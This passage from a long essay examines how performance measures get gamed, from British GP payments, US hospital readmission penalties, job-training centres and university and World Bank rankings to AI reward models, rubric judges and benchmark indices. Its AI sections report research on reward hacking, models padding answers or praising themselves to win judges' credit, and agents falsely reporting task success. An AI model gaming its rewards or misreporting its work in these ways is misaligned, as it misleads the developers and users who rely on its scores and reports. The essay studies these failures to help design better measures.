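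Ho and colleagues' three-year estimates may also understate the benefit of payment. Care was already improving before 2004, but an indicator at 90% cannot keep rising by five points a year. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would then predict more progress than was possible, making the framework look less effective than it was.

Better records could raise some scores without better care, because the framework counted a patient with no recorded result as having missed the target. Suppose a practice has measured 70 of its 100 patients with high blood pressure and found 49 under control. Its score is 49%. If it measures the other 30, which is useful in itself, and finds 21 under control, its score rises to 70% although nobody's blood pressure has changed.

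Some practices also gamed the targets outright. Blood-pressure readings that counted towards payment tended to be lower than readings at other times of the year, and to match the payment target. Practices could also exclude patients they considered unsuitable for a treatment. In 2005, they excluded 13% of patients from the flu-vaccination indicator, according to *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*. Many exclusions were surely justified, but doctors had a financial reason to judge doubtful cases unsuitable.

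That study also found that the size of the payments was unrelated to the likely health gain from each indicator. In the incentive models, the best weight on a measure depends on how much value an improvement in that measure adds. A practice that set its priorities by payment size would therefore not have been prioritizing the largest health benefits, even if it reported its figures honestly.

Recorded quality fell sharply when payment stopped. Part of the evidence comes from *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of Scotland, which dropped the framework in 2016, with England, which kept it. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and Aragón, 2024) found that some checks for people with serious mental illness changed immediately when their indicators left the framework,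 and again when the indicators returned. The doctors may have stopped doing the work or only stopped recording it.

Hospital admissions and deaths are better checks, because family doctors did not supply those figures. By the third year, emergency admissions that might be prevented by good care for the rewarded conditions had fallen by 7.7% relative to unrelated emergency admissions, though other policies may have contributed. Deaths from the rewarded conditions fell no faster than in comparable countries. The use of more than 100 indicators therefore led to little measurable neglect, but there is also little evidence that it helped people live longer.

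### Readmissions and deaths in American hospitals

The English ratings and the doctors' framework contained many measures, but neither paired a particular target with a measure of the harm it might cause. American policy on hospital readmissions comes closer to testing such a pairing. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010. Since October 2012, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has cut payments under the program to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. The first penalties covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

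A hospital can reduce readmissions by preparing patients better for life at home. It can also do so by turning away people who need a bed, some of whom could die. Death rates are therefore an obvious counterbalancing measure, and Medicare already published them. From 2009 to 2012, the median hospital readmitted 22.9% of its heart-failure patients, and 11.3% died within 30 days of admission, according to *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization*.

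However, a hospital has up to roughly six times as much money at stake on readmissions as on deaths and all other clinical outcomes together. Readmissions can cost a hospital up to 3% of its basic Medicare payments. Deaths count in a separate scheme that redistributes 2% of those payments, and in recent years only a quarter of a hospital's score in that scheme has depended on clinical outcomes.

Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that the readmission rate for the penalised conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Researchers still disagree about whether this led to more deaths.

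Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) studied about 8 million Medicare hospital stays. After the penalties began, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose more than expected from earlier trends, by about 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.4 for pneumonia. The researchers found no such rise for heart attacks. If the penalties caused the rise, they led to about 25 extra deaths per 10,000 heart failure discharges.

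Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, also used Medicare records but found no evidence that the programme increased deaths. Deaths after discharge from heart failure and pneumonia were already rising before the programme, and the rise did not speed up when the government announced the penalties or began to impose them.

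Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the programme. Wadhera and colleagues compared the change in death rates from one period to the next, while Khera and colleagues looked for a change in the trend's slope. When deaths are already rising, small differences in how researchers project that rise can create or remove an effect of a quarter of a percentage point.

It also matters whether deaths are counted from admission or discharge. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, which weakens the case that the programme killed people. If hospitals began to discharge dying patients a few days earlier, more deaths would occur after discharge even though nobody died sooner. But Medicare's published measure, which counts deaths within 30 days of admission, can miss deaths that a refused readmission might cause. For example,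 it would exclude a patient who spent a week in hospital and died 25 days after going home.

National averages can also hide differences between groups. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (2019) compared death rates after heart attacks with rates projected from earlier trends. The death rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than projected among Black patients and about as projected among white patients. Readmissions followed similar trends in both groups. These results give no sign that pressure to reduce readmissions raised deaths after heart attacks.

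### How much of the fall was real

Medicare adjusts readmission rates for how ill a hospital's patients are, using the diagnoses the hospital records. If 20 of a hospital's 100 patients return and Medicare expected 20, the ratio of actual to expected readmissions is 1. If the hospital starts recording more diagnoses, Medicare may expect 22 to return, which would lower the ratio to 0.91 even though 20 patients still return.

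*Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern nationally. Around the time the programme began, a change in electronic claims let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. Allowing for this roughly halved the estimated fall in risk-adjusted readmissions. The new format would have made patients look sicker anyway, so hospitals had not necessarily gamed the measure.

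Hospitals can also avoid a readmission by keeping a returning patient under observation, which Medicare does not count as an admission even if the patient stays overnight. Zuckerman and colleagues found that observation stays for the penalised conditions rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. But if hospitals had been replacing readmissions with observation stays, readmissions should have fallen most where observation stays rose most, and they did not.

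In a later study, Wadhera and colleagues (2019) counted every return to hospital, including emergency visits and observation stays. For the penalised conditions, total returns within 30 days increased even though readmissions fell, because emergency visits and observation stays grew by more. This doesn't prove that hospitals substituted these visits for readmissions, since patients who were treated and sent home may not have needed admission.

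Combining deaths and readmissions in one measure would at least prevent a hospital from looking better because patients died before they could return. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* tested such a measure on about 345,000 admissions to 204 hospitals, counting in-hospital deaths together with readmissions within seven days. The estimated variation between hospitals was four times as large as with readmissions alone, so the composite separated good and bad results more clearly. But it left out deaths at home, the deaths researchers disagree about.

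In 2023, *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality* referred to an ongoing debate over whether such schemes make outcomes worse. In 2025, Medicare's administrators decided to base the programme's penalties on two years of data instead of three and to include patients in private Medicare Advantage plans. These changes apply from the budget year beginning in October 2026. The readmission measure will be more current and cover more patients, but it will still not include deaths.

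### One measure after another in American job training

Officials who discover gaming can replace the measure, but the gaming can move to the new one. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, provide the clearest record of this, following a federal job-training programme as officials replaced its performance measures several times.

The programme aimed to raise the lifetime earnings of poor people by teaching them skills. More than 620 local centres ran it. Lifetime earnings take decades to observe, so the US Department of Labor judged centres on the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Centres that beat their targets received slightly larger budgets.

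Under an earlier version of the programme, the centres chose when to close each case. They could delay closing the cases of people without jobs, and some cases stayed open for two or three years after the trainee's last contact with the programme. When a new law took effect in the early 1980s, the department therefore required centres to close a case after 90 days without training.

The centres learned to choose when to close cases within the 90 days. If a trainee had a job when her training ended, they usually closed her case at once, before she could lose it. If she had no job, they waited until she found one, or until the last permitted day if she didn't. Without this freedom, employment rates would have been about 20% lower.

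Courty and Marschke found that, at the end of the year, centres delayed closing unemployed trainees' cases mainly when the centres were just above their target. This is harder to defend than waiting in general, which could be a sensible way to help someone find work. Suppose a centre needs 64% of its closed cases to be in work to get an award. It has closed 100 cases, 65 of them with jobs, and has five unemployed trainees left. If it closes those five cases now, its rate falls to 61.9% and it loses the award, but if it waits until next year, it gets the award. A centre at 80% could close all five and still get the award, and one at 40% would miss it either way.

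Strategic reporting seems to have harmed trainees as well as distorting the figures, since their earnings rose least at the centres that did it most. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke likewise conclude that it damaged the programme's real aim. Staff who spend time deciding when to close cases have less time to train people.

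The department also used a cost measure, meant to reward efficiency, which divided spending by the number of trainees with jobs when their cases closed. Because each centre's budget was fixed, any trick that raised the employment count also improved the cost measure. With $1 million to spend, a centre that reports 200 people in work has a cost of $5,000 each, and one that reports 250 has a cost of $4,000. This is a clear case of shared error, and it meant the cost measure could not act as a counterweight to the employment count. The cost measure also pushed centres towards quick placements and away from longer training.

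In 1990, the department phased out both measures. It began checking whether trainees were employed three months after their cases closed, and how much they had worked and earned in the meantime. This removed much of the benefit of timing case closures, because a centre could no longer succeed by choosing a single favourable day.

Courty and Marschke then asked staff at 16 centres how they had responded. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered this part of the survey said that case managers had begun to monitor people until the three months were up. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All the administrators said that they neither helped the trainees nor contacted them again after that.

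Some of this support probably helped people keep their jobs, so the new measure may have been better than the old one even though centres worked to the deadline. Three months of help with childcare helps a trainee more than a well-timed form does. But it doesn't teach her a skill, and the survey can't show whether she was still in work a year later.

The department also added incentives to discourage centres from favouring applicants who were likely to find work anyway. In *Curbing Creamskimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke studied what happened when the reward for enrolling people from particular groups changed. Case workers enrolled more people from the groups whose reward had increased, so the incentives worked between groups. Within each group, however, case workers could still choose the applicants most likely to succeed. For example, if the reward is adjusted for age or education, a case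 worker still has a reason to prefer the more confident of two applicants with the same age and education.

*Performance Standards and Improving Government Performance* cites a 2002 report from the General Accounting Office, a federal watchdog, which found that gaming still influenced who got access to training. Koning and Heinrich (2013) found that other agencies' move to contracts that paid providers only for results increased job placements among people who were easier to employ but did not make their jobs last longer. They also found gaming, though it had little effect on the programme's outcomes.

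Courty and Marschke conclude from this history that officials should plan to revise their measures, because local staff know the work better and officials can't foresee every trick. In *A General Test of Gaming*, they suggest detecting gaming by checking whether a measure's correlation with the real aim drops once staff are judged on it, as it did in the organisation they studied. The test needs good data on the real aim, which can be expensive to get. In this programme, a proper evaluation of just 16 centres took seven years and cost an estimated $21 million.

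### Columbia's class sizes

Published rankings combine many measures into a single list, so a university can climb by improving one component or by misreporting it. *US News & World Report*, an American publisher, ranked Columbia University joint second among national universities in 2021. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, doubted some of the figures behind the ranking and published *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* in February 2022.

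Class size counted for 8% of a university's total score. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus counted classes in the university's public course directory and estimated the true share at 63% to 67%. He also questioned figures on teachers' qualifications, which counted for 3%, and on spending, which counted for 10%.

Columbia reviewed its data and admitted in September 2022 that some of its methods had been outdated or incorrect. Its new figure for small classes was 57.1%, even lower than Thaddeus's estimate. Columbia came 18th in that month's ranking.

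If the ranking had multiplied the share of small classes by its weight, the error would have changed the score by about 2 points out of 100. The real formula was more complicated, and other figures also changed, so class size alone can't explain a fall of 16 places. But scores near the top of such lists are close together, so a couple of points can matter a lot.

The ranking's other components did not expose the error. A university can have excellent graduation rates whatever the size of its classes, so the publisher had no contradiction to notice. Thaddeus, who knew the university, found the error by counting class sizes from an independent record.

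### China's place in Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. It averaged scores on ten equally weighted topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes. A single item, such as the time needed to register a company, could count for about 2.5% of the total.

In this case, the people compiling the index changed the data. The 2018 edition ranked China 78th, but an internal review later found that it should have been 85th. Staff had altered figures for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, each of which counted for a tenth of the score. Together, the changes added less than one point out of 100 but moved China up seven places. The review also found irregularities in the 2020 figures for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

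People inside the bank reported the problem in June 2020. A law firm hired by the bank to investigate concluded in September 2021 that the bank's leaders had pressured the staff who changed China's figures. The bank's former chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected the findings about her. The bank published the report and announced the end of the index on the same day.

With ten topics and dozens of items, the staff could look for the changes that would raise China's total and seem easiest to justify. When a score is an average, adding components reduces the weight of each one but gives anyone who wants a particular result more ways to get it.

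The bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and reports scores by topic without an overall ranking. A government can still press for a higher score on taxes, but it can no longer use that score to offset a poor result on credit in a single ranking.

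## Training AI models on several rewards

AI developers can train copies of one model on different sets of measures, optimize each copy as hard as they like, and then compare the copies on a measure not used in training. A government can't make this kind of comparison with its health service, because it can't run the service twice, once with five measures and once with fifty.

### How a score can rise while quality falls

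Developers often train a language model with a reward model, in these steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers train the reward model to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, and under the standard formula a lead of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
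4. Developers usually subtract a penalty if the language model drifts far from its original version.

Best-of-*n* sampling is simpler and leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates *n* answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model. A larger *n* optimizes more strongly for that score.

The reward model is most reliable on answers similar to the ones people compared in its training data. As training changes the language model, its answers become less similar to those. The reward model overrates some of the new answers, and training then makes them more common.

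In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have been expensive. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised against a proxy and treated the gold model's score as true quality. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

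For best-of-*n* sampling, they found that the gold score follows this formula:

*d* × (*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, *α* is how fast quality improves at first, and *β* is how fast the improvement wears off. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, for example, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a quality of 0.83. Quality peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, which is lower than with 10.

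Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that there was still no clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. A larger language model gained less from training but over-optimised by about the same amount, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

### Combining several reward models

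Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar set-up with five proxy reward models instead of one. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree.

They combined the five scores in three ways. They took the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which was a multiple of the variance. An invented example shows how these work, with a penalty of half the variance:

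| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

The mean ranks the first bad answer above the good one, while the other two methods rank it below. No method helps with the second bad answer.

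Coste and colleagues used best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Quality never fell with the minimum or the penalty, but it fell with the mean when the data was mislabelled. All three methods still produced better final answers than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with mislabelled ones.

Reinforcement learning, the method in the numbered steps above, was harder to control. The minimum and the penalty reduced over-optimisation, but ended it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for drifting from the original model. To do this with a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality suffered considerably.

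This is good evidence for using several measures, but the experiment's set-up made them more likely to work. The researchers mislabelled comparisons at random, so the wrong labels didn't favour any particular kind of bad answer. Human raters may share a bias, which all five reward models could then learn.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences for two of its three tasks. To get more variety, the researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. They could then compare groups of five reward models that shared their pretraining with groups that did not.

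The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two of them with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Combining them therefore helped. In one comparison on summaries, a larger evaluation model scored the chosen summary above the original model's summary for this share of prompts:

| What chose the summary | Share of prompts |
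|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

However, the members of even the most varied groups shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers were lists. Nobody looking at the human comparisons would have expected this, because only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. Training on preferences about summaries doubled their length and led the model to copy more from the source text. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, presumably because a summary with less information contains fewer mistakes.

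Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models tend to give different scores to borderline answers but can all make the same error on answers unlike any in their training data. Training pushes the language model towards such answers. Penalizing differences between the scores can't help there, because the reward models all give similar scores.

Later research has tried to reduce the computation that groups of reward models need, or to make the groups more varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single model that had three scoring layers, and both designs did about equally well. But the researchers again used a gold model in place of people, so the test can't show whether the single-model design would share more of the errors that human preferences introduce. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews several such methods,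 cites work that stresses diversity in the reward signals.

### Limits instead of fixed weights

In an ordinary composite reward, each component has a fixed weight, so raising a component always raises the total, however high that component already is. Moskovitz and co-authors (2023) found that each component of their composite had a level beyond which raising it further was harmful. They replaced the fixed weights with constraints.

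*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this method and adapts it to a single reward model. Developers first train a model without restraint and plot its reward against a gold score to find the reward level at which quality peaks. They then train another model to reach that level while staying close to the original model. The weight on the reward changes during training depending on whether the model has reached that level.

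Suppose a chatbot's reward includes a score for detail, and users like more detail up to a score of 6. If the score has a fixed weight, raising it from 6 to 9 adds as much reward as raising it from 3 to 6. A constraint at 6 removes the incentive to go higher. This resembles Manheim's argument that a fixed standard relieves some of the pressure on a measure.

The weakness is that developers need a trustworthy measure of quality to find the right level. They may also have to find that level again if they change another component, since users might want less detail once answers are better organised.

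### Dozens of criteria and one judge

Reward models compress quality into one number, and many developers now use rubrics instead. A rubric is a checklist for a particular question, and another AI model, the judge, uses it to score each answer. For a question about a sore throat, the criteria might include giving the likely cause and explaining when to see a doctor. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

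*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to train models on questions that have no simple right answer to check. An AI model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer, and sorts the criteria into four categories:

- Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety, and missing one invalidates the answer.
- Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
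- Optional criteria cover style or extra depth.
- Pitfall criteria cover common mistakes and omissions.

Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses many specific measures, including some counterbalancing ones, as a well-designed scorecard would. However, a single judge often scores them all, so the measures are less independent than they look. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. The bias includes a preference for long answers, flattery and claims within an answer that it is good.

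Suppose a rubric has 26 equally weighted criteria and an answer meets 8 of them. If the judge also gives credit for merely mentioning a criterion's topic, lengthening the answer to mention ten more of these topics raises its score from 31% to 69%, even though it still meets only 8 criteria. Adding criteria won't fix this if the judge makes the same mistake on the new ones.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using rubrics that averaged about 26 criteria per question in the sample they analysed. The judge that scored answers during training was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, in others. A panel of three leading models that played no part in training scored the same answers on the same criteria.

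At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, so testing it on ordinary answers gave little indication of how it would perform during training. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the medical questions.

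The difference between the judges also appeared on HealthBench, an outside medical test. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

Both judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge, but the mix was nearly the same. This suggests that combining several rubric judges could have the same problem as combining several reward models.

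### What the checklist leaves out

A better judge can't correct for something the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel answers from before and after training on medical questions with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The panel also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

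| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The weighting of the rubrics likely explains this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the answer to be correct or to leave something out. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, in the second. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

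Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predicted this kind of effort diversion for attributes left out of an objective. It happened despite a long list of measures, because most of them rewarded the same thing. It is also hard to avoid when writing rubrics, because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

The stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality by more than half on medical questions and by about four-fifths on science questions. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and the panel consists of AI models, which may be biased. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. This doesn't establish that its overall ratings are right, so the medical result would be stronger if doctors had also preferred the original answers.

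### Whether added criteria help

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the obvious remedy of adding criteria that penalise padding and false claims. They also suggest changing the weights or updating the rubric during training, but they tested none of these. They cite a 2025 study by Yun He and co-authors, who saw models write long evaluations of their own answers to get higher scores from the judge and proposed criteria to discourage this.

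*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that quality still rose and then fell. Adding a correction for length did not lessen the decline and may have made it worse. Length was evidently only part of the cause, so a counterbalancing measure for length left the other causes in place.

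Adding a reward seems more promising when it brings in a different source of information. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study in which combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions that have a definite answer worked better than using either alone. Much of the benefit may have come from covering more kinds of question, since the two rewards applied to different questions and neither could correct errors in the other. The mathematics rubrics described in the survey are closer to a real counterbalancing measure, because they penalise bad reasoning that would pass a check of the final answer alone.

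Another approach is to improve the criteria. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that decide whether an AI agent completed a task, such as a customer-service request. These judges tend to pass agents that fail but confidently report success. The researchers had a program repeatedly reword the judge's rubric so that its verdicts would match the known outcomes of past attempts, then tested the final rubric on new tasks.

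On customer-service tasks, the new rubric passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a general-purpose rubric. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper describes it as roughly half as many. The percentages match 6 and 9 wrong passes out of 52, so the difference comes from three attempts. The same three attempts account for the difference in overall agreement with the true outcomes, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.248).

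Quinn and colleagues used the rubric only to grade attempts that agents had already made. If developers trained an agent to score well on it, the agent could learn to produce whatever the new wording rewards. The result is therefore weak evidence that better wording makes a judge more accurate, and no evidence yet that it prevents gaming.

### Measures kept out of training

All of these experiments depended on a measure that training could not optimise. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the training score was highest at or near the end, so developers watching only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check the final system against held-out human judgments, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

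A held-out measure should also come from a different source than the rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues used two held-out evaluation models, only one of which was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. That one showed fewer cases in which further training made answers worse, probably because it shared some of the reward models' errors.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends a check of this kind every 20 training steps. A stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers as the training judge, and developers track how far the training judge overrates them. They also track the training reward, because a remedy might reduce gaming only by slowing training down.

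When developers hold the measure they trust most out of training, they often give up the best one to train on. Mahmoud and colleagues would probably have got better answers by using their panel as the judge, but they would then have needed another way to find out which of the panel's mistakes the model had learned to exploit. The panel also took a lot of compute, because each check required all three models.

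They therefore tried a cheaper check that needs no outside judge. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this likelihood rose and fell with the panel's score and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The check might stop working if developers trained the model to score well on it.

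Developers can also make a held-out measure unreliable by using it to choose between versions of a model. If 20 versions are equally good and the test has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the 20 scores will be nearly 4 points too high on average. A developer who picks that version needs a new test to measure how good it is.

The same argument can apply to parts of a model's output. OpenAI said in September 2026 that during reinforcement learning, its automated graders do not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. If graders rewarded this reasoning directly, training could make it look better, which would make it less useful as a check.

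*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation might tune its contribution to score well on a public test, so the paper proposes combining public and private tests with audits. The evidence comes from simulations, which can't show how real organisations would respond.

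### What carries over to human organisations

Findings about the measures themselves carry over best from AI training to organizations. Five reward models trained on the same preferences can all be wrong at once, and so can five surveys sent to the same hand-picked customers. What the measures cover also matters in both settings. The rubrics rewarded complete answers more than concise ones, and answers became bloated. Similarly, one English hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments.

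The strength of the incentive also matters both in AI training and in companies. An imperfect measure can improve quality under a mild incentive and reduce it under a strong one, so a company might do better to weaken a bonus than to add another measure. But nobody can use the AI experiments to calculate how large a bonus should be, because the pressure in them came from generating 12,500 answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and a manager's bonus doesn't work that way.

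The psychological argument for using several measures is that they remind a manager of her goal. The AI experiments can't test this because it is about what people believe, so the failure of a group of reward models isn't evidence against it.

People also have norms. British family doctors largely kept providing treatments that earned them nothing, perhaps because they thought patients needed them. The closest counterpart in these training runs is the penalty for drifting from the original model, but it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

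The risk of being caught also affects AI models and employees differently. Suppose a trick earns 1 point, and an audit catches it 1% of the time and deducts 50 points. The trick still earns half a point on average, so training will tend to favour it. A bank employee might refuse the same gamble because she could lose her job or because she thinks it is wrong.

That makes training look like a harsher test of a set of measures than most workplaces. But the models in these experiments could change only their answers, while Wells Fargo employees could delete the phone numbers needed for a customer survey. Gao and colleagues warned that more capable AI systems might manipulate their reward models, and that the formulas in the paper might then no longer hold.

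## AI benchmarks and composite indices

The scores in those training runs were mainly for developers. Once a model is ready, its developer also publishes its results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Customers use these results to choose a model, so developers have a strong reason to score well. Most evaluations combine several benchmarks because no single one covers everything people do with a model.

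### From a table of results to one number

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 16 core types of task. Besides accuracy, it measured calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency where possible. It reported these side by side, so a reader could see when an accurate model was also slow or often toxic.

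Most people now see a single score instead of separate benchmark results. One of the best-known scores, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, combines nine tests, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) each make up 25% of the score, and individual tests make up between 5% and 15%.

The research group Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index differently, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that each model has one general ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is:

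1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the published scores. If *s* is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and 27% on one with a difficulty of 160. Its ability is 150 either way, so switching to harder tests doesn't make the model look worse. Models also don't all need to take the same tests. Artificial Analysis now also publishes an index of this kind, the Progress Index.

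This method has a drawback for anyone who wants measures to counterbalance each other. If scores on a benchmark barely depend on general ability, its slope will be close to zero, and it will hardly affect any model's result. A test of whether models delete files without permission might have little effect on the index because it measures something different from the other benchmarks.

### One model, three scores

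A weighted average includes tests that disagree with the rest, but it depends heavily on which tests are in it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, reported a score of 61.2 for Astra on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. Within days, the index had moved to version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis gave the same model 53.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
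|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

All the scores fell because the new tests were harder, but they fell by different amounts. Astra went from fourth of these five models to joint first, and its lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from 0.3 points to 6. The older table had made Astra look barely better than Sol.

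Artificial Analysis (2026) published enough detail to show where most of the 6 points came from. The last column multiplies each change by the component's weight. For AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, the column uses the company's current rule, under which 20 Elo points (a rating based on head-to-head comparisons) equal one point out of 100.

| Component of version 4.3 | Weight | Astra compared with Sol | Effect on the total |
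|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unknown answers not made up | 5% | +41 points | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 10% | +19 points | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about +90 Elo | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | +9 points | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| Factual accuracy | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |

Two components with 15% of the weight account for about two-thirds of the gain. One of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, was new to the index, and Astra did much better on it than Sol. Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations. The revision that added Terminal-Bench 4.0 also halved the weight of GDPval-AA, from 20% in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 10% in version 4.3.

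There is no reason to think the company wanted to help OpenAI. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back changes to keep the index stable during recent launches, then brought some forward because models were improving so fast. It dropped one science test, GPQA Diamond, because the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score. These reasons are sensible, but other sensible choices could have left Astra in fourth place.

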